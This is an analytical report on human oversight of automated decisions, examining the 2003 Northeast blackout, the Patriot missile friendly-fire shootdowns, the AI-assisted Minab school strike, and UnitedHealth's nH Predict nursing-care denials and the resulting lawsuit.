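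NERC's policies gave both control area operators and reliability coordinators the authority to cut off customers in an emergency, and the responsibility to do so if necessary. But FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. The Task Force concluded that MISO therefore lacked the authority over FirstEnergy that a coordinator needed, but that it should still have issued directives to FirstEnergy.

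These two findings are hard to reconcile. FirstEnergy might well have obeyed an emergency directive, and NERC's policies would have supported MISO in giving one. But a coordinator that doubts its right to give orders is likely to hesitate, especially if the order would black out part of a city. The Task Force also recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they cut power to customers under approved guidelines, which suggests that fear of blame could deter even operators with clear authority.

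In practice MISO mostly dealt with slower problems. Its main tool was transmission loading relief, a procedure for cutting power trades that overload a line. It usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM for the same procedure. The request was for a cut of 350 MW, far more than the usual 25 to 50 MW, so the operators stopped to find out why AEP needed it. The Star–South Canton line failed while they were still discussing it. The cut would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

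### How the Task Force divided the causes

The Task Force defined a cause partly by asking whose duty it had been to anticipate and deal with a problem. This brings its findings closer to judgements about responsibility than those of an air accident investigation, although it did not decide legal liability. It identified four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how vulnerable the Cleveland and Akron area was to falling voltages.
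- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that their system was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy had not controlled the trees under its lines.
- The reliability coordinators had not given effective diagnostic support as events unfolded.

NERC found seven violations of its rules. FirstEnergy committed four, including failing to make the system safe within 30 minutes and failing to warn its neighbours. MISO committed two, by not alerting other coordinators and by using out-of-date information to monitor the grid. MISO and PJM shared the seventh because they had no joint procedure for problems near their boundary.

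FirstEnergy's larger share is reasonable. It had not trimmed trees often enough, it owned the alarm software, and its operators could have disconnected customers without asking anyone. They also had their own contingency analysis but did not consult it that afternoon. MISO's failures removed a check on FirstEnergy's mistakes. The rules also had gaps. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) notes that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO when it lost a critical control-room function such as its alarms.

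### From voluntary rules to binding instructions

In 2003 NERC could find violations but could not punish them. The Task Force's most important recommendation was that Congress make the reliability rules mandatory, which Congress did in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. That section lets FERC, the US energy regulator, certify an organisation to set and enforce reliability standards, subject to FERC's approval, as FERC explained in a 2026 order. FERC chose NERC, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

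NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) now governs a coordinator's orders. It requires companies that run transmission lines, generators or local distribution networks to comply with their coordinator's operating instructions, unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A company that cannot comply must tell the coordinator why, according to a 2026 FERC filing that lists the standard among those in force. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* shows that the standard has also applied in New Brunswick, Canada, since October 2017.

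A company may no longer refuse only because its own screens show no problem. Like the rule that crews must follow TCAS, this turns what might have been advice into an obligation. The coordinator is also obliged to act, and NERC's compliance table puts its failure to do so in the same "severe" category as a company's failure to obey.

Other standards cover the information coordinators have about the grid. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011) approved rules meant to ensure that coordinators have the data to assess their areas and that they act promptly when the grid exceeds critical limits. According to FERC, IRO-002-7 now covers monitoring, and IRO-008-3 requires coordinators to do their own analyses.

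### Would the power to command have helped?

For most of that afternoon, clear authority over FirstEnergy would not have helped MISO much. MISO did not know that Harding–Chamberlin had disconnected until it reviewed its records that evening. Its computers had received the signal but displayed it as a change in a circuit breaker's state, and operators had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. When MISO called FirstEnergy at 15:36, it was warning about a failure that had already happened. An order based on that information could have been wrong, and FirstEnergy would have had to take time to carry it out.

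The Task Force describes MISO's contingency analysis tool as effectively out of service, but it also reports that the tool showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them in FirstEnergy's system. If MISO's operators did have those results, they would still have needed to work out which violations were real and urgent.

Authority could have mattered more after 15:41, when MISO's contingency analysis was working again and 24 minutes remained. FirstEnergy's operators were only beginning to accept that something was wrong. A coordinator with undisputed authority could have ordered them to cut off customers without first persuading them that their screens were out of date.

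Clear authority might also have changed what MISO did before that day. In August 2003 it still regarded its estimator and contingency analysis as under development. An organisation that is accountable for failing to give an order has a stronger reason to finish the tools it uses to judge when one is needed. This incentive to prepare seems a better argument for binding instructions than any order MISO could have given at 15:05.

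FirstEnergy might not have been able to carry out even a correct order. The company had no automatic system for cutting off customers when voltages fell, and it could disconnect relatively few by remote control. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. To cut off more than a fifth of the demand around Cleveland and Akron, they would probably have had to send staff to switch off circuits by hand, with less than 25 minutes to do it.

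## Patriot missiles 2003: machine classifications and seconds to object

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of US Patriot air defence batteries had about a minute or less to judge their computers' output, far less than the nearly two hours FirstEnergy's operators had a few months later to discover that their alarms had stopped. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in the war. They hit a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March, killing both men on board, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Each time, soldiers believed they were firing at an incoming missile.

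### How Patriot classifies an object

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a van from which its crew controls them. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), one officer in the van identifies objects and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires the missile.

The radar follows each object and records its position and movement as a track. The computer compares the track with stored criteria for different threats, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so one approaching a Patriot battery would probably be aimed at the battery.

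The battery also interrogates the object's transponder through the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system. A friendly aircraft should reply with the right code, in the unencrypted Mode 1 or the encrypted Mode 4. Patriot's computer counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed.

The crew's right to fire at a track also depended largely on how the computer had labelled it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, notes that Patriot units in Iraq had no assigned role against aircraft. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

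### Approval and veto

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level automation scale.

| What the operator does in time | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Fires | Fires |
| Objects | Does not fire | Does not fire |
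| Nothing | Does not fire | Fires |

The modes differ only when the operator does nothing. A system that needs approval then holds its fire, which protects friendly aircraft if the crew is slow or unsure, while a system that fires unless vetoed protects whatever an enemy missile is about to hit. Requiring approval protects friendly aircraft only if an unsure crew withholds it. A crew that approves everything the computer labels as a missile will fire at the same tracks in either mode.

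In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, argues that Safeguard's logic was a poor fit for the lower, more crowded airspace where Patriot operates. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step.

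### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. At 02:48 Kuwait time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was at 17,938 feet and had just started to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for an IFF reply, got none and fired in self-defence.

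The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The ministry's figure has better support because the RAF investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles.

Even with a minute, the Patriot crew had few ways to check the classification. Their Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The Patriot crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would have made no difference if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power.

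The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew's best check would have been to wait, because the Tornado's path was changing as it descended and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats, with less attention to Iraq's own weapons or to recognising false alarms.

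The Tornado's crew did not know that IFF could not identify their aircraft. Ground staff had tested the equipment successfully before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the appropriate times. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the equipment had responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Crews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they would use it only if they knew of the fault.

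The RAF inquiry also criticised the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. They covered many kinds from around the world, and a Tornado descending normally towards its base could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also listed the rules of engagement as a contributory factor, along with flight routes that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

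US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The RAF inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but regarded the rules as part of the problem. The RAF's explanation is more useful, because some transponders will fail in a large air campaign, and a friendly aircrew's survival should not depend on a single device.

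### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings on the shootdown. On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from near Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile, and its crew concluded that they were the target. Each report made the people at the other sites more confident that the track was a missile.

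Hawley explains how that confidence led to a launch. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

The Washington Post reports instead that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. However, according to Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery to "launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account. If Hawley is right, the director had authority over the launch but not control, because the director's words caused it before he intended to fire.

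The accounts also differ on what the crews were looking at. Central Command concluded that they had mistaken the jet for a missile. In 2017 Hawley wrote that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the crews could not have avoided the mistake by studying the jet's flight path more carefully, because the track they were watching was not the jet's.

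Interference could also explain why a second report was so misleading. Suppose each battery has a 1% chance of reporting a false missile. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But if the same interference always affects both radars, the chance stays at 1 in 100, and the second report adds no information.

An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not done so. Hawley called the recommendation hindsight bias and thought the crews had done what the Army had taught them. In December 2004 Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. The standby arrangement seems a more serious fault than the director's failure to abort. Commanders had added it to give people time to think, but a crew could not make a launcher ready without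 also letting the computer fire it.

### Authority without the ability to supervise

Hawley argues more broadly that the Army gave crews the authority to overrule Patriot without giving them the means to supervise it. Automation had changed their work from operating a weapon to monitoring one. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described this work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Monitoring requires crews to stay attentive for long periods when almost nothing happens, then make a judgement very quickly.

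To judge well in that minute, an operator has to know when the computer is likely to be wrong. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training did not cover this. After the 1991 war the Army shortened training and used less experienced crews. An Army board found that training had emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley concludes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

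He therefore sets a stricter test than having a person at the controls. Supervision is effective only if soldiers really make the final decision, and accepting the computer's recommendation without question does not count. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the phrase and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. In the engineers' ordering, the crews' authority exceeded their ability. (Researchers have since tried to calculate how much a human contributes to such a weapon's decisions.)

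Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's operating procedures were "largely automatic" and recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

The evidence that better training would solve the problem is weaker. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, a unit that had not met its training goals made mistakes like those of 2003, including simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. This suggests that software changes were not enough, but the test included no well-trained unit for comparison. By 2017 Hawley himself was no longer sure what adequate training would be, and he thought it might be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.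 If so, the Army would also need to limit what the computer can classify as a missile and when it can fire.

### When delay also kills

A crew that waits for certainty may let a real missile through. In 2003 Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, which could have made a missed intercept much worse.

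A simple calculation shows why a crew might reasonably fire while still in doubt. Let p be the probability that a track is a real missile, M the number of people it would kill if nobody stopped it, and F the number who would die if the track were a friendly aircraft. If the crew must choose at once and an intercept would succeed, firing saves lives on average when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as:

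p > F / (F + M)

If a missile would kill 20 people and a friendly aircraft carries two, firing is the better choice whenever the probability that the track is a missile is above 2/22, or about 9%. The crew should then fire even at some tracks that are probably friendly.

The calculation leaves out the option of waiting, which would probably have saved the Tornado. It also requires a realistic value for p, which the display does not supply. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so even a very low error rate could lead to several aircraft being classified as missiles. The two mistaken shots were about one per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units.

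The risk also differed by type of target. Of the ten tracks that US units engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A single case is weak evidence, but it supports the RAF inquiry's view that the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The case for firing quickly is much stronger for ballistic missiles.

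After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting. Hawley also accepts that an attack by many missiles at once could overwhelm operators who tried to control every shot. The Defense Science Board's proposed safe return corridors for aircraft would avoid some of this trade-off by reducing the number of friendly aircraft a crew has to recognise.

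More than twenty years later, the US Navy made a similar mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Truman. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship's new watch did not know its IFF system was malfunctioning, and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts despite other signs that they were friendly. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that investigators found the captain had a poor understanding of the situation and his team could not help him regain a clear one.

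### AI-recommended targets and the Minab school

Armed forces now also use AI to help choose targets on the ground. Commanders usually decide how much time there is to check a building, because, unlike a missile, it is not approaching.

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. Its possible role in a strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, has drawn particular attention. The strike took place on 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites a Bloomberg report that 123 children died, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission that put the total death toll at more than 150.

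The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI systems helped staff process large amounts of information in the wider campaign, while people made the final decisions on what to attack and when. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. Neither statement establishes what Maven did in the school strike.

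The more specific claims come from officials who described an internal Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. The Pentagon has not published the full inquiry. The officials said the school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and that the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The officials also said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

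Palantir says it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The available reporting does not show that AI independently chose the school as a target. If the officials' account is correct, people created the original error by failing to update a record, and others missed it partly because they expected the software to catch it. FirstEnergy's operators relied on their alarms in much the same way.

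Time pressure may have made the error harder to catch. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Planners can work in parallel and prepare in advance, so they could spend longer than that checking each target. But the officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. They also cited cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians.

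The UN-backed mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. This finding is not a conviction, and the report containing it is not binding. The finding concerns how the attacks were carried out and does not settle how much Maven influenced the choice of target.

According to a source cited by Bloomberg, Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such a tool could have found the analyst's observations about the school only if it had access to the separate system where the analyst had recorded them.

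## nH Predict: predicted recovery times and the end of insurance cover

An American health insurer deciding when to stop paying for a patient's nursing care has days and the patient's medical records, while a Patriot crew had only about a minute to judge a computer's classification. Even so, patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, of letting a program called nH Predict set the date. The program estimates how long a patient will need care. UnitedHealth says the estimate only guides care and that doctors decide what the company pays for.

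### Who pays for nursing care after hospital

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and other providers for care. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer pays for that member's care. By 2023, more than 30 million people, a majority of those eligible, had chosen Medicare Advantage, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

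After a stroke or a bad fall, many older patients leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. An average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907. Traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days in a facility if the patient needs them, and a Medicare Advantage insurer must provide the same basic cover. But the insurer receives a fixed payment and keeps more of it if the patient goes home sooner.

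Nursing facilities have the opposite incentive. For decades, many made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, so an outside estimate of recovery time has a legitimate use. Some studies have also found that Medicare Advantage patients did at least as well as others despite receiving less care in these facilities.

The insurer makes two decisions. Before admission, it approves or refuses the stay (prior authorization). During the stay, it decides when to stop paying and sends the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. The patient can remain in the facility after coverage ends but may have to pay the bill. The complaints about nH Predict mostly concern the decision to stop paying, while most of the published statistics concern prior authorization.

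### How the program estimates a stay

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for several insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 for about $2.5 billion. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the program in a 2023 series, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces. They report that it takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities, and looks for similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

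naviHealth has not published the calculation. The simplest method of this kind would take an average:

predicted stay = total days that similar patients stayed / number of similar patients

Suppose five similar patients stayed 9, 11, 13, 15 and 35 days. The predicted stay is their average, 83 / 5 = 16.6 days. If an insurer stopped paying after day 17, it would save nothing on the first four patients, who had already left, and would leave the fifth without cover for 18 days. A more refined method could reduce this problem, but some patients will always recover more slowly than others with similar records.

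The length of past stays depends on when insurers stopped paying as well as on how fast people recovered. If insurers cut stays short and naviHealth adds those stays to its database, later predictions will become shorter, and they will look accurate as long as insurers keep to them. Outsiders cannot check whether this happens. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth had published no scientific study of how well nH Predict performs.

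### Two patients and their predictions

In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which used naviHealth to manage such stays, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

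A naviHealth medical director had reviewed Walter's case and, two days before the denial, cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer qualify. This met the formal requirement for a doctor's decision on paper, but the doctor was using the prediction as evidence of Walter's condition, and a prediction based on other patients' recoveries cannot show whether she had recovered.

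Dolores Millam's insurer was UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business. She entered a nursing home on 3 August 2020 after surgery on a broken leg. Her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks, but nH Predict predicted a 15-day stay. A couple of days after the predicted date, she received notice that UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying. She stayed until late October, and the bill came to almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that UnitedHealthcare had to cover it in full.

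These cases are consistent with a program that set the dates when cover ended, but reporters and lawyers hear mostly about disputed denials. Patients who recovered fully and went home on the predicted day had no reason to contact them. Before Millam won, an outside review organisation had sided with UnitedHealthcare, so at least one reviewer outside the company thought she no longer needed daily skilled nursing.

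naviHealth told STAT that its tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and helps to inform families and providers about the care a patient may need. UnitedHealthcare gave a similar account to the Minneapolis newspaper in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), and added that only medical directors make coverage decisions, using Medicare's criteria.

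### A target for following the prediction

The most direct evidence against that account is a press report about how naviHealth managed its staff. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor advised. KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* (2023) summarises STAT's original story, in which staff described pressure to end payment "in lockstep" with the program.

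One per cent of a 15-day prediction is only 3.6 hours. If the company instead measured each employee's average, someone with 20 such patients would have 300 predicted days and a margin of three days. If one patient needed ten extra days, the other 19 would have to leave a total of seven days early for the employee to stay within the margin.

Stays that average close to the prediction may only mean that the forecast is accurate, and estimating the human share of a decision from such adherence rates requires further assumptions. The threat of discipline is stronger evidence of control, because it gives staff a reason to follow a prediction they believe is wrong. If the reports are accurate, staff who departed from the prediction too often could have lost their standing at work or even their jobs, a much more serious loss than the benefits clerk's five minutes.

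The target would also shift attention from the program to the managers. If staff were free to ignore nH Predict, it could be only a guide, as UnitedHealth describes it. A manager who ties performance reviews to its output gives it control, even if the program is unchanged and medical directors keep the right to decide.

No court or government inquiry has independently confirmed the target. The Senate subcommittee mentions performance goals that required reviewers to keep strictly to the algorithm, but its source is STAT's reporting.

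### Denial rates in the Senate report

The subcommittee's own findings come from more than 280,000 pages of documents and data that it obtained from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its majority staff wrote the report. These are UnitedHealthcare's initial denial rates for prior authorization:

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
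| All care in facilities after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. The overall denial rate barely changed, so the company had not become stricter about all requests. The subcommittee also found no sign that Medicare Advantage members had become healthier in ways that would reduce their need for this care.

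The increase is much harder to trace to nH Predict. The figures cover requests for admission and do not record when insurers ended stays. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the program did not make admission decisions. An internal presentation from January 2022 described naviHealth staff completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement, but the company said the document was mistaken if it implied that the program made those decisions.

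UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other software. In early 2021, it tested a model for approving requests automatically, and reviews became faster and denials increased. According to an internal committee's minutes, the extra denials were due to evidence missed by the original reviewers. If so, some of those denials may have been correct.

The rates for all facilities also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealthcare has since submitted sworn evidence in court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this. On that evidence, nH Predict cannot explain the part of the increase that came from those hospitals.

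The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites the Senate report as confirming that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The Senate report itself, however, dates naviHealth's takeover of admission requests to 2021. Both dates could be right if UnitedHealthcare first used the program to predict lengths of stay, as it did for Millam in 2020, and gave naviHealth the admission requests later.

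Figures on ended stays may eventually settle more of this. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, reports that in 2026 he and Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the same three insurers, Humana, UnitedHealthcare and CVS. They asked Humana how many notices ending cover it had issued, how long patients had stayed beforehand and how many appeals had succeeded, and sent the other two similar letters. Investigators could learn most by comparing the dates when cover ended with the predicted dates, especially for patients whose recovery had gone badly.

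### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that patients win about 90% of appeals against these denials, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 90% figure, the best-known number in the dispute, covers only the denials that someone challenged, but many people have since repeated it as nH Predict's "error rate".

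Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 10 of them, and the insurer reverses 9. If every appeal reaches the right answer, 9 denials were wrong and 1 was right. The other 990 could all have been right or all have been wrong, so the total number of wrong denials is somewhere between 9 and 999. In general:

lowest possible error rate = reversed denials / all denials

highest possible error rate = (reversed denials + denials nobody appealed) / all denials

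For this insurer, the reversal rate is 90%, but the error rate could be anything from 0.9% to 99.9%.

The range of possible error rates narrows when patients and providers appeal more denials. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department, covers requests to 19 insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Out of every 1,000 denials, 180 were appealed, 171 were reversed and 820 went unchallenged. If a reversal means an error, at least 17% of the denials were wrong, and the share could be as high as 99% if all the unchallenged denials were wrong too.

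naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* gives UnitedHealth's own reversal rate as 99.7%. These are official findings, and they make naviHealth's first decisions look unreliable, but they again concern admission.

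A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the evidence. The patient's doctor may have since sent in missing records. The Lokken plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth approves any appeal that reaches a late stage, which prevents patients from completing the process and going to court. If so, some reversals are tactical. Appeals can also uphold a wrong denial, since Millam lost twice before she won.

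The people who appeal are also not a random selection. Those with the strongest cases have more reason to try, which would make the unchallenged denials sounder on average than those that are appealed. But appealing takes stamina, and many patients are too ill to do it or have no relative who could do it for them. Millam's daughter estimates that she made 100 phone calls.

Checking a sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, avoids this problem. The inspector general did this in an earlier study of requests from 2019, which the Senate subcommittee describes, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules. That study covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so 13% is not nH Predict's error rate either, but it shows that the share of wrong denials can be far lower than the share reversed on appeal. Nobody has published a similar check of the decisions to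 end nursing stays.

### The rule on individual assessment

Since January 2024, federal rules have limited how Medicare Advantage insurers can use such predictions. An insurer may refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained how these rules apply to software in a February 2024 memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*.

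The memo's example closely resembles nH Predict. An insurer may use a program to predict how long a patient will need care, but it cannot end payment based on that prediction alone, according to WHCA's *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule*. McDermott's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More*, a law firm summary, explains that the insurer must consider the patient's own circumstances and present condition. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* quotes a broader statement that a program does not comply with the rules if it determines cover from a larger data set instead of the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations or clinical notes. The insurer is responsible for compliance even if another company built the program.

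The reasoning in Walter's case would be hard to defend under this rule, but the rule is less effective against an adherence target. A reviewer who reads the patient's notes, knows that a longer stay could bring a reprimand and then agrees with the prediction has not relied on the prediction "alone". The Senate subcommittee recommended further rules to stop predictive software from unduly influencing human reviewers. Such rules would have to cover targets and discipline, since these determine whether a reviewer can realistically disagree.

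### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and other patients and families filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth and naviHealth, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors.

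UnitedHealth asked the federal court in Minnesota to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the plaintiffs had not completed Medicare's appeals process. On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two claims to continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) notes that the ruling recorded the plaintiffs' claim that some people became sicker or died during the appeals.

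The surviving legal claims depend on documents in which UnitedHealthcare told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their insurance claims. The court therefore has to decide whether the company kept that promise, which would be difficult if a doctor signed every denial but had little freedom to refuse. It does not have to decide whether nH Predict was accurate, or apply a statutory test for automated decisions like the one in European data protection law.

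UnitedHealth then tried to limit discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over evidence. It wanted discovery to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced doctors, and only in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025 (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce much of what the plaintiffs had requested, including documents on what naviHealth designed the program to achieve and whether it meant the program to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covered documents on government investigations, oversight of the program by UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. She also required the company to name the medical directors and care coordinators involved in ending cover for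 300 potential members of the class.

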